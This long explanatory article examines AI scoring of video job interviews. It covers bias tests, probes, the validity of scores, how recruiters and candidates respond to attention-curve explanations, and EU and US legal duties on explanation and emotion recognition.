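Journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, did this in 2021 with a commercial product from a Munich start-up. The software analysed voice, language, gestures and facial expressions to produce a personality profile. The broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes how the team made several hundred clips in two ways. An actress repeatedly gave the same interview answers in the same manner but in different outfits. Video producers also edited recordings of a varied group of people, changing one factor each time.

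The software attributed quite different personality traits to the same person depending on the background. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* identifies the company as Retorio and reports that glasses also changed the assessment.

The edited clips are the stronger half of the experiment because they keep the candidate's behaviour identical and change only the background. An actress can't repeat a two-minute answer exactly, so some of the difference between outfits may come from a slightly warmer smile. Repeated takes in the same outfit would show how much scores vary for that reason. The edits may leave traces, though, such as a flickering outline around the hair, and these could affect a model more than a real bookshelf would. Replacing one plain wall with another would test for that.

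The same clips would make a good test of attention curves. A researcher could run both versions of a recording through an attention-based scorer and compare both the scores and the curves. If the score changed but the curve did not, the constant-attribute argument would hold for that model in practice.

Testing for accent bias requires a different edit. Software can now resynthesise an answer in another accent with the same words and nearly the same timing, although synthetic speech may introduce its own oddities. The tester should start from the audio even for a text-only scorer. If the speech recogniser repeatedly misrecognises words because of a candidate's accent, the errors appear throughout the transcript and can lower the score.

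This kind of test is easy to automate for written applications. *Is my AI Recruiting biased?*, a 2026 PyCon DE talk, presents an open-source tool that uses a language model to write synthetic CVs, then creates pairs that differ only in markers such as name, gender or ethnicity and submits both versions to a recruiting system. An interviewer built on a language model could be tested the same way on transcripts. If it chooses follow-up questions, the tester would have to compare whole conversations, because a different name or accent might lead to a different second question.

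### Probing the model's internal vectors

A probe is a small classifier that predicts an attribute, such as a candidate's gender, from the vectors inside a trained model. Attention pooling should make this prediction fairly easy for attributes that stay constant throughout the interview. If every hidden state contains the same component, the weighted average contains it too, whatever the weights are. Averaging therefore preserves an accent, while it mixes a smile at second 12 with everything around it.

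*FairCVtest Demo* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2020) simulates recruitment with a system that scores CVs and lets the user choose how much bias to put in the training scores. The experiments showed that the scoring model could extract sensitive information from unstructured data and use it unfairly in combination with the biases in the training data.

A developer can also use a probe during training, to remove what it finds. *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023) does this for gender in face images by adding a penalty to the training loss:

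$$\Delta = \log\big(1 + |\,0.9 - P(\text{Male} \mid x)\,|\big)$$

$P$ is the probe's estimated probability that the person is male. The penalty reaches zero when the probe outputs 0.9 for everyone, so the network minimizes the penalty by giving the probe no information that distinguishes men from women.

This requires gender labels, which employers may not have for their candidates. *Don't Judge Me by My Face* (2021), a later paper by Hemamou and others, presents a method for asynchronous video interviews that doesn't need them. According to its abstract, existing systems rarely provide proof that their decisions are unbiased or that they don't use sensitive information. Hemamou and others assume that a face contains enough information about gender and ethnicity to replace the labels. Face recognition software turns the candidate's face into a vector, and training then discourages the interview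 model from forming internal vectors that match it.

According to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the field, this method removed sensitive information about as well as methods trained on explicit gender and ethnicity labels. But it relies on what can be guessed from a face, so an accent or a speech disability that can't be guessed that way would probably stay in the model.

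Probes can detect information that the score doesn't depend on. Figures from Booth and colleagues illustrate this, although their gender classifier used the input measurements rather than a network's internal vectors. The classifier predicted gender almost perfectly from voice (0.99), yet the voice model's adverse impact ratio was a respectable 0.87. It predicted gender less well from facial measurements (0.79), but the model that used those measurements was by far the least fair.

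One attempted remedy was to standardise every measurement separately for women and men, which ought to hide gender. For words, it instead made gender easier to predict, raising predictability from 0.73 to 0.99. This is probably because most people never use most words, so most counts are zero. Standardising turns a zero into one number for women and a slightly different number for men, so even an unused word reveals the person's gender. Yet the model's adverse impact ratio hardly changed, at 0.88. An auditor can use a probe to decide where to look, but needs a group comparison or an edited recording to establish that anyone's score was affected.

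### What the scores predict

None of these tests checks whether the label is valid. HireNet's label is a recruiter's reaction, so if recruiters favour confident talkers who turn out to be mediocre salespeople, the model should learn to favour them too, and faithfulness tests won't detect the problem.

Some labels have even less to do with the job. Many researchers have trained models on First Impressions, a set of 10,000 clips, each about 15 seconds long, in which observers judged people's personality and whether to invite them to an interview. Malik and Goecke (2022), in *I am empathetic and dutiful, and so will make a good salesman*, cite a finding that the personality judgements account for 91% of the variation in the invitation scores. The "invite" label is therefore close to a restatement of how agreeable and organised a stranger seemed in a short clip.

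Psychologists also check whether a selection test would give the same person a similar score on another day, and whether the score predicts anything the employer cares about. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, trained models on words, voice and facial behaviour from 1,073 mock interviews and retested another 99 people. Models trained on interviewers' ratings of personality had mixed reliability and some validity, while those trained on interviewees' self-reports had little of either. The better models predicted academic outcomes, but the study did not test job performance.

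The correlation between a person's two scores averaged 0.50, with about 16 days between interviews. If scores follow a normal distribution, a candidate who scores in the top half the first time has a two-in-three chance of doing so again. People give different answers on different days, so the model isn't the only source of the inconsistency. But a candidate who receives a detailed explanation of one score should know that a second attempt might have produced a rather different score.

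*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024) reported better results from real applicants. Four of the five researchers worked at HireVue. Their models score 15 competencies from transcripts alone. The researchers left out voice and face partly because of the group differences Booth and colleagues had found.

Automated scores correlated at 0.66 with trained evaluators' ratings, and scores from two interviews about six weeks apart correlated at 0.72. In five organisations, with 1,124 people in total, the scores correlated at 0.24 with measures of job performance, such as customer satisfaction at a call centre or a supervisor's rating of maintenance workers. In earlier research, the correlation for structured interviews scored by people was 0.32. Under the same normality assumption, an applicant with an above-average score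 has about a 58% chance of being an above-average performer, compared with 60% for a human interviewer. The automated scores predict performance only slightly less well, but neither method is accurate enough to justify telling a rejected candidate that they would have been bad at the job.

In the training data, gaps by gender, race and age were small, ranging from −0.14 to 0.06 standard deviations, after training that penalised such gaps. The researchers inferred these characteristics from video thumbnails, using software that had classified race correctly 87% of the time in an earlier study. Misclassifying people would make a real gap look smaller. The comparisons did not cover accent or disability.

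The scores may not measure the competencies they are named after. Scores for different competencies correlated at 0.58 on average, and the communication score correlated more strongly with scores for other competencies than with human ratings of communication. Suppose a model highlights a sentence as the reason for a low "composure" score, and deleting the sentence raises that score. The explanation is faithful, but the score may reflect a general impression of how well the person talks, even though the display presents it as a finding about composure.

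In *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025) found that words predicted cognitive ability best, and that neither voice nor nonverbal behaviour improved on them. They recommend using only words to assess it. They also found that scores from models trained on observers' impressions of intellect related better to other outcomes than the impressions did, but the models had limited success in separating intellect from other traits. *Better job application systems* (2025) argues for training models on validated measures, such as tests of mental ability, instead of potentially biased judgements.

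In both studies that measured what video adds to words, it added almost nothing. An attention curve over facial movements therefore explains the part of an interview score with the weakest evidence behind it. Video may still be useful for assessing personality or sales talent, which may show in a face more than cognitive ability does.

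## How recruiters and candidates use explanations

An attention curve affects a hiring decision only through the person who looks at it. A recruiter might rewatch the highlighted seconds and notice that the score is wrong, or might find the score more convincing. No known published study has given recruiters or candidates attention curves over interview recordings and measured what they then decided. The available evidence is indirect and comes from related situations, such as applicants reading about an automated interview or people screening CVs with AI advice.

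### The user study planned in 2019

In *Slices of Attention*, Hemamou and colleagues announced plans for an annotation task and a user study. They wanted to estimate what proportion of an interview's moments are important, and to build an interface that would give candidates useful feedback and make decisions more transparent to recruiters. The abstract of Hemamou and colleagues' 2023 paper mentions better predictions and an analysis of social signals, but doesn't mention users. Hemamou completed a PhD on the subject in 2021 and lists its aims as predicting hirability, inferring social competencies and comparing the results with psychological research. EASYRECRUE may have tried out an interface privately.

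In later work, Rahman and colleagues hoped HirePreter would one day support recruiters and coach interviewees, but left both to future work. Wang and colleagues had people audit E-AVI's observations and also evaluated its answers to follow-up questions, but did not test whether these helped recruiters make better decisions.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a September review of AI recruitment, outlines the kind of experiment that is missing. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to work alone, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and a rationale linked to evidence. They would record how long decisions take, how often reviewers correct errors, how serious the remaining errors are, and whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups of candidates. A test of attention curves would also need a group that sees highlights at random moments, to check whether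 any benefit comes simply from watching part of the recording twice.

### Trust, understanding and accuracy

Studies of explanations measure different outcomes, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the others. Trust is how far people rely on a system, or say they would. Understanding is whether they can correctly describe what the system did, for example by predicting how a change in the input would affect the score. Decision accuracy is whether their final decisions are right.

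Hemamou and colleagues wanted HireNet's display to win recruiters' trust, but trust can rise without making recruiters any better at spotting wrong scores.

Suppose a model gives the right pass-or-fail verdict on 60 of 100 candidates, as judged by a later, fuller assessment. A recruiter sees each verdict and either follows or reverses it. The table compares two hypothetical displays with no display.

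| Display | Right verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 54 |
| Persuasive | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 58 |
| Informative | 54 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 66 |

With the persuasive display, the recruiter follows 90% of verdicts instead of 70%, whether they are right or wrong. Accuracy rises from 54% to 58% because the model is right more often than not. But the recruiter catches only 4 of the model's 40 errors, down from 12, and would be more accurate by accepting every verdict. This display would look like a success in an experiment that reported only trust or average accuracy. The informative display is better because the recruiter follows more of the right verdicts without following more of the wrong ones.

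### Recruiters who receive AI advice

*Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 HR managers based in Germany compared a plain AI dashboard with versions that added one of three explanations. One listed the important features, another gave counterfactuals (changes that would have led to a different recommendation), and the third summarised the model's general criteria. An attention curve is closest to the list of important features. As the title indicates, an explanation did not guarantee understanding. How helpful, trustworthy and accessible the managers found the explanations also depended on how much they knew about AI.

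Recruiters' enthusiasm for a display of attention weights would be weak evidence that it works. Liem, Langer and colleagues (2018) note in *Psychology Meets Machine Learning* that hiring managers often choose unvalidated personality measures over sound ones, perhaps because the unvalidated ones are easier to use, seem more efficient or leave the manager more control. A colourful curve above a video is also easy to use and leaves the final decision to the recruiter.

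Explanations can also displace what people already know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants played hiring managers who screened CVs with help from a language model. They studied ten past hiring decisions, then judged each new candidate before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, earning $0.075 for every correct decision. The researchers calibrated the task so that the AI was more accurate than people who had only the same ten cases, but less accurate than people who also had relevant information of their own, so it made sense to defer to the AI only without such information. Showing the AI's reasoning increased trust but crowded out the knowledge that only the participants had.

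The participants had already committed to an answer, so they were not just using the explanation to avoid thinking about the case. Like them, recruiters often have private knowledge, such as a candidate's warning about a poor connection. But written reasoning is probably more persuasive than a curve, and participants paid a few cents to play managers have less at stake than a recruiter filling a post.

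Better AI can also make people less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a paper on gender bias in recruiting, describes an earlier experiment on "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they performed worse than inexperienced ones. The experiment concerned the quality of the AI, not the explanation, but it is relevant here if a polished display makes a mediocre model look good.

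However, the same paper cites research by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a study of 15 service-sector firms found that where managers seemed to make more exceptions to a job test's recommendations, the people hired did worse on average. This is only an association, since a manager with few good applicants may have to make more exceptions. Still, an explanation that merely encouraged recruiters to overrule scores could do as much harm as one that encouraged them to accept scores.

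Some experiments did find benefits. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance on AI, cites one in which contrastive explanations that anticipated people's misconceptions improved their decision-making skills. A contrastive explanation explains why one outcome occurred instead of another that the person might have expected. An attention curve can't do this because it compares moments in the interview, not outcomes.

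The same paper cites experiments in which "cognitive forcing" reduced overreliance. Cognitive forcing means designing the interface so that people have to think before they accept advice, for example by making them answer first or by giving only part of the explanation. An interview platform could easily hide the score and curve until the recruiter has entered a rating. This may not help much, though, because participants in the CV experiment answered first and still relied on the AI's reasoning instead of their own knowledge.

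### A recruiter sees a peak at a pause

A candidate might have a 0.44 probability of being hirable, just below a cut-off of 0.5. The attention curve might be nearly flat except for a peak at second 20, where she stops talking for three seconds. This is realistic because a still jaw was one of the features that distinguished HireNet's video attention peaks.

The recruiter will probably conclude that the pause made the candidate fail, because the score is low and the display highlights nothing else. The recruiter could then easily decide that she was nervous or did not know the answer. If she had a higher score of 0.56, the same recruiter could take the same peak as a sign that she thinks before speaking. The attention weight supports neither interpretation, because it does not show whether the pause raised or lowered the score.

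A highlight may not mark something a person would have noticed, though people also tend to assume that it does. *Explaining First Impressions* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that compared the attention maps of models answering questions about pictures with the places where people looked, and the two did not seem to match. A recruiter who finds a peak at an odd moment may dismiss it or, more dangerously, invent a reason for it.

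A signed contribution would at least show whether the pause raised or lowered the score. Suppose the pause contributed −0.05 compared with an average moment, on the scale the model uses before it converts the score into a probability. The candidate is 0.24 short of the cut-off on that scale, so the pause accounts for about a fifth of the gap. If the contribution had been +0.05, the pause would have raised the score, and the recruiter would have to drop the original explanation.

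A counterfactual answers the recruiter's question more directly, because it gives the score the candidate would have received after a stated change. If cutting the pause raises the probability only from 0.44 to 0.45, she still fails. If cutting the confused sentence that follows raises it to 0.53, she passes. The recruiter then has a reason to listen to that sentence and judge whether it is as damaging as its effect on the score implies. Recruiters can make that judgment well, but they are poor at guessing how a neural network processed three seconds of silence.

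Such precise figures may persuade people more than a curve does, but like the curve, they describe only the model. Researchers would therefore also need to test whether a counterfactual display helps recruiters catch more wrong scores.

Developers could remove some misleading peaks before anyone sees them. Escalante and colleagues describe a method by Kim and Canny for self-driving cars, which uses attention to find image regions that might matter, then keeps only those that influence the output. Hemamou and colleagues adapted their peak-finding procedure from that research, but they don't describe an equivalent of the second step. Such a step might have removed the pause at second 20 before the recruiter saw it.

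### How applicants react to explanations

Applicants often dislike being judged by software. *Applicant reactions to algorithm- versus recruiter-based evaluations of an asynchronous video interview* (Oostrom, Holtrop and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies that found several negative reactions to evaluation by algorithm. Employers might hope that explaining the system would reduce these reactions.

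The most encouraging result comes from a field study of 152 job applicants, *Building trust in automatic video interviews using various AI interfaces* (Suen and Hung, 2023). Using AI in an asynchronous interview increased applicants' cognitive trust (roughly, their belief that the system is competent) compared with an interview without AI. A tangible and transparent AI interface increased both cognitive trust and affective trust (feeling comfortable with the system), but the interface's immediacy made no significant difference. Because applicants reported their own trust, the study shows that transparency can reassure people, but not that the system deserved their trust.

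In an experiment at Saarland University, Langer, König and Fitili (2017), in *Information as a double-edged sword*, showed 120 students a video of a virtual character interviewing an applicant and adapting to her nonverbal behaviour. The researchers varied how much information participants received about the technology. More information indirectly made the employer more attractive, because participants felt better informed and more openly treated, but it also had a direct negative effect that cancelled this out. Half the students studied computer science, but experience with computers made no difference.

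Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021), in *Spare me the details*, then tested two kinds of information, separately and together. They divided 124 German students into four groups of 31. One group read what the program analyses, such as eye contact, smiling and voice pitch. Another read why an employer would use it, for example because it can infer job-relevant personality traits. A third read both, and the fourth read neither. All four groups then watched the video. The table shows their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5 for transparency and fairness and from 1 to 7 for the other two.

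| Information | Transparency | Fairness | Emotional creepiness | Privacy concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.84 | 2.72 | 3.37 | 4.38 |
| What it analyses | 3.08 | 2.31 | 4.08 | 5.07 |
| Why employers use it | 2.97 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.49 |
| Both | 2.71 | 2.81 | 3.83 | 4.85 |

Participants who read only the reasons rated the interview 0.49 standard deviations fairer than the two groups who learned what the program analyses. Those who read only what it analyses had more privacy concerns than everyone else, by 0.45 standard deviations. Information about what the program analyses also made the interview feel creepier and accounted for about 12% of the variation in that rating. None of the information made the employer more attractive than giving no information did, and the group that received the most information did not find the process more transparent.

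The groups were small, so the 95% intervals for the fairness and privacy differences are wide, running from just above zero to about 0.9. Only two of the seven predictions about these four reactions were supported. The effect on creepiness has the strongest support. If attention displays have the same effect, telling candidates that the system gave weight to their lips at second 12 may unsettle them more than it reassures them.

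Perceived fairness, like trust, depends on what people believe about the system. Participants could not check whether the program could really infer personality, so an employer could presumably gain the same approval with a false justification.

These experiments also tested something quite different from explaining a score. Participants received the information before watching someone else's interview. The video included something like a live explanation, with signal lights for nonverbal behaviour and a running analysis of the applicant's smile, but every group saw it, so the experiment could not measure its effect.

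### A candidate who is told to change

Advice is more useful to a rejected candidate than reassurance. Suppose a platform shows him that attention peaked at second 12, when he pressed his lips together, and suggests that he avoid this next time. Attention weights don't show whether that moment raised or lowered his score, but even if it lowered his score, the advice could easily backfire.

In the earlier worked example, a candidate who took the attention peak as a warning and dropped the harmless greeting would see his probability fall from 0.44 to 0.32. Replacing one behaviour with another also changes the hidden states, so even a correct signed contribution for the old recording can't predict the new score, and the platform would have to score a new recording.

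A candidate who follows advice and then scores higher can't be sure why, because automated scores can vary a good deal between one person's interviews. Candidates who seek advice after an unusually low score tend to score higher next time whatever they change, and many will credit the advice.

Some systems base their advice on whether a behaviour goes with higher or lower scores. Escalante and colleagues mention one by Naim and others, which uses a regression model to recommend how interviewees could raise their hirability score. But a model trained on past interviews learns which behaviours accompany good ratings. Confident people may smile more and also give better answers. If so, forcing a smile will do little to impress a human recruiter and will leave an anxious candidate with less attention for the question.

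Advice can also change what the interview measures. *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces on job candidate*, a field study with real applicants, examined whether different AI interfaces affect impression management, meaning people's efforts to control how they come across. These efforts can make selection more or less valid. If thousands of candidates learned to keep their lips still at second 12, still lips would soon indicate which candidates had seen the advice.

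Candidates already trade tips of this sort. In *Automated hiring platforms as mythmaking machines and their symbolic economy*, Grenier and Chartier-Edwards (2024) collected 139 Reddit posts and 16 YouTube posts about HireVue in February 2023 and found job seekers and self-described experts exchanging dubious information about how to satisfy the system. Most of these experts were still exploiting fears of video analysis, though HireVue had already dropped it. Most of the Reddit posts came from a forum devoted to bad recruitment experiences, so they don't represent applicants in general. An unsigned attention curve would make such rumours look scientific without correcting them.

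A platform could test advice based on attention peaks much as a deletion test checks a highlight. It would give some candidates advice about their attention peaks and others advice about random moments, then ask all of them to record the answer again. Recruiters who did not know which advice a candidate had received would rate both recordings. If the two groups improved equally, the improvement would be due to practice rather than the attention curve.

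## What the law requires and what interview vendors disclose

A rejected candidate may have a legal right to an explanation. Lawmakers have placed three different duties on employers that score interviews: to notify candidates that software will assess them, to audit the software for bias, and to explain individual decisions. An attention curve covers one answer by one candidate, so it could help only with the third duty, which European Union law has developed the furthest.

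### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them significantly. The regulation's preamble lists online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Employers can still make such decisions in some circumstances, such as when the candidate explicitly consents. The candidate can then demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the candidate to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

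The leading interpretation of that phrase comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal. An Austrian court found that this information was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at her score.

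The Court of Justice held that an explanation must concisely and intelligibly describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. A company can't refuse to explain because its system is complicated, nor can it meet the requirement by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. HireNet's three attention equations would therefore fail the test, although they are accurate.

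"Actually applied" comes close to the definition of a faithful explanation, so a merely plausible one would not be enough.

An attention curve meets part of this standard, because the weights are part of the calculation and a graph is concise. But the curve shows only when the weight was high, so a candidate who sees a peak at second 12 can't tell whether the model responded to the lips, the angle of the head or a fall in tracking confidence. The curve also omits the value the model gave that moment, so the candidate can't tell whether it raised or lowered the score. CK knew that her data had equal weights and still could not make sense of the refusal, and a candidate who learns that second 12 had four times the average weight is in much the same position.

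The Court suggested that, for profiling like that in CK's case, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the earlier finding that the candidate who paused would have passed without one confused sentence. It would explain her rejection better than the whole attention curve does.

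It is less clear how this would work for video. CK's score drew on factors such as date of birth, address and sex, and the effect of a different address is easy to state. A one-minute recording yields thousands of measurements, so somebody has to choose which changes to report. An employer could truthfully tell a candidate that a better example in the third answer would have changed the result, without mentioning that a better camera would have too.

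Vendors may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that national law can't impose a general rule denying access on that ground. The company must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. In an interview case, this could let an independent expert test an explanation against the model, which a candidate couldn't do alone.

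### When a recruiter also looks at the score

A 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA weakens an argument many employers will make, that Article 22 does not apply to them because a recruiter makes the final decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

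By analogy with the SCHUFA case, an interview score could be an automated decision if recruiters almost always follow it. The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA supplied scores to other companies, whereas an interview vendor may process recordings on the employer's behalf. A recruiter who watches the recordings and often departs from the scores would also have a much stronger case that the decision was not automated than one who only glances at a ranking.

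In the earlier hypothetical comparison, a persuasive display made the recruiter follow more of the model's verdicts, right or wrong. An employer that added attention curves to support human judgement could therefore end up with recruiters who draw more strongly on the score, which would bring its hiring decisions closer to the automated decisions that Article 22 restricts.

### The AI Act's explanation and its uncertain start date

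The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies less on this distinction. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, and Simmons & Simmons' *EU AIA draft guidelines on high-risk* (2026) includes systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates in its list of these uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that the classification depends on the system's intended purpose and that human involvement does not affect it.

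A provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people. Profiling includes automated processing that evaluates someone's behaviour or predicts their performance at work, so an interview scorer is very unlikely to qualify for the exemption. *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, gives two examples from the draft: software that ranks applicants by scoring their oral answers is high-risk, while an assistant that only schedules interviews is exempt.

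The draft also treats components that jointly influence a decision as one system, so a vendor probably could not present its attention display as a separate, harmless viewing aid if the same product scored the candidates.

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask the organisation using a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be based solely on automated processing. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

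An attention curve shows neither the role of the system nor the main elements of the decision. Recruiters might never have opened recordings with a probability below 0.5, or they might have read the score only after entering their own rating. Nobody can learn this from the model. The main elements of the decision may include things outside the interview, such as a missing qualification or a stronger candidate. The employer, not the vendor, owes this explanation, so it would have to record how its recruiters used the score.

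It is unclear whether a candidate can use Article 86 in December 2026. The Future of Life Institute's online edition of the act gives the article's starting date as 2 August 2026. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the act and entered into force on 27 July, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and most of the duties on providers and employers, now apply to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027.

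Article 86 is outside Chapter III, and the omnibus does not list it among the postponed provisions, so a candidate could argue that the right has existed since August. An employer could reply that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that no recruitment system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

Article 111, also amended, covers high-risk systems that were already on the market or in use before the postponed rules apply. The act binds operators of such a system only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this would also exempt an employer from Article 86 if it keeps using an older scorer, even after December 2027. Developers often retrain models, and it is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant design change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or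 not the design changes.

Rejected candidates in the EU should start with the GDPR because it already applies. Article 86 of the AI Act may later help those whose recruiters did more than approve the automated score.

### Why the word "anxious" matters

The postponement does not affect the AI Act's bans. One of them prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

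The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* state that the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace also covers candidates during selection and hiring. They limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, posture or typing rhythm. The guidelines are not binding (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and the Court of Justice has final authority on interpreting the Act.

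For attention displays, the crucial distinction is between detecting a movement and inferring a feeling. Software recognises an emotion if it infers that a person is happy, but not if it only detects a smile. Similarly, a system may detect that someone is whispering but may not infer fear from it.

| Caption at an attention peak | Likely position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| "Lips pressed together" | Outside the ban, if the system does not use the movement to infer an emotion |
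| "Anxious", inferred from the lips | Prohibited |
| "Smiling to please the interviewer" | Prohibited, because the Commission includes intentions |
| "Tired", inferred from the eyes | Outside the ban, because fatigue counts as a physical state |
| "Anxious", inferred only from the transcript | Outside the ban, because text is not biometric data |

The prohibition clearly covers detecting anxiety. The Commission's examples of prohibited practices include an exam system that tracks students' eyes to detect anxiousness, and devices that employers use to measure employees' anxiety. A vendor can't avoid the prohibition by changing "anxious" to "has an anxious attitude", because the Commission warns in its guidelines against relabelling emotions as attitudes.

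Hemamou and colleagues themselves interpreted a few of HireNet's attention peaks as signs of stress and ingratiation. A product that automatically printed such comments beside a candidate's face would be legally different. The ban might also cover a vendor that omitted the captions but told recruiters in a manual to read lip movements as stress, since the product would then serve to infer emotions, with a person completing the last step. If a recruiter sees an unlabelled peak and decides unprompted that the candidate was nervous, a human has drawn the inference, whereas the ban concerns AI systems.

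Removing the caption does not guarantee that a system avoids the ban. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that a system placed on the market may be banned simply because it can infer emotions. Some research models also predict ratings such as confidence from faces and voices. The Commission wants "emotion" to be interpreted broadly, and its list of examples is not exhaustive, so a developer could not safely assume that confidence doesn't count as an emotion.

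The rules may be slightly less strict for interview coaching. The guidelines allow a call centre to use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results don't reach human resources staff and can't affect the person's assessment. A practice tool that kept its results from every employer would resemble that case, but the same feedback given during a real application would not.

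### Notice, audits and reasons in the United States

American rules mostly come from states and cities, and until recently they focused on notice and discrimination. The table lists the three duties separately for four of these rules.

| Rule | Notice | Audit | Reasons for an individual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act (in force since 2020) | Before the interview, with consent | None, though employers that rely solely on AI to choose whom to meet in person must report applicants' race and ethnicity | None |
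| New York City Local Law 144 (enforced since July 2023) | At least 10 business days before use | Yearly, by an independent auditor, with a public summary | None |
| California employment regulations on automated decisions (October 2025) | None | None required, but anti-bias testing can count as evidence in a discrimination case | None |
| Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024 | Before the decision | Yearly impact assessment by the employer | Principal reasons for an adverse decision |

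The Illinois act is the only one of the four written specifically for recorded interviews. Before the interview, an employer must explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses to evaluate applicants. No attention curve exists at that point. A sentence such as "the system analyses your words, voice and facial movements, and gives some moments more weight than others" would come closer than a curve to meeting this requirement.

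The New York City audit compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity, using a version of the adverse impact ratio described earlier. For a tool that produces scores, everyone above the median counts as selected, and the auditor compares each group with the highest-scoring one. If 42% of one group and 56% of another score above the median, the first group's ratio is 0.75. The auditor needs only scores and group membership, so a company can publish a complete audit without being able to explain any score. The audit does not have to cover disability or accent. The law applies only if the tool replaces human discretion or substantially assists it, and employers can interpret that condition to their advantage.

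California's employment regulations give the analysis of facial expression, word choice and voice in online interviews as an example of an automated decision system. They apply existing discrimination law to such systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. Those records could be more useful to a rejected candidate than a curve of attention weights, because a lawyer could use them to compare scores across groups.

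California's separate privacy regulations are closer to the European approach. The state's privacy agency completed them in September 2025 and gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. If a system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in matters such as hiring, the regulations let people ask how it processed their information to produce an output about them. An attention curve would be about as poor a response to that request as to one under the GDPR.

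Colorado's 2024 act went furthest in requiring reasons for individual decisions. After an adverse decision, the employer would have to state the principal reasons, including how and to what degree the AI contributed, and offer a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal. A signed contribution with a stated zero point might form part of such a statement, but an unsigned weight could not be a reason for rejection. The legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 and continued to debate its substance, so the current requirements may differ from the 2024 wording.

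### What vendors disclose

No interview vendor is publicly known to show attention weights to employers or candidates. This is only moderate evidence that none does, because client dashboards are not public.

HireVue has disclosed more than most interview vendors. In January 2021 it announced that it had dropped visual analysis, explaining that its language analysis had improved and that the visual component added little to its predictions for most jobs. In 2022 it published an explainability statement, a general account of how its assessments work. That statement and its 2026 guide for customers contain roughly the kind of information that the Illinois act requires before an interview.

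An individual explanation requires more. HireVue's feature importance analysis could provide some of it, particularly if the company also disclosed whether each highlighted phrase raised or lowered the score. Although HireVue can run this analysis, a rejected candidate may not receive the result.

Because HireVue's interview assessments score only transcripts, they also fall outside the EU's ban on emotion recognition, as the Commission interprets it. They would still be high-risk under the draft guidelines, because that classification depends on a system's purpose, not the type of data it uses.

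### Complaints about scored interviews

The best-known American disputes have been about what a system collected or claimed to infer, not the quality of an explanation. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue's use of facial analysis, which the group called unfair and deceptive.

In *Deyerler v. HireVue*, job applicants sued HireVue under Illinois's biometric privacy law, which requires companies to get informed consent before collecting scans of facial geometry. A federal judge allowed claims to proceed in February 2024. An accurate explanation of a score would be no defence to such a claim, because the alleged wrong occurred when the company collected the data.

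In the same month, a federal judge in Massachusetts let job applicant Brendan Baker pursue a claim against the pharmacy chain CVS. Baker alleged that CVS had used HireVue interviews, with facial analysis by Affectiva, to assess candidates' honesty without giving the notice required by the state's lie detector law. As with the European ban, the legal risk came from the trait the system supposedly detected. A vendor that labels an attention peak "evasive" would invite the same argument.

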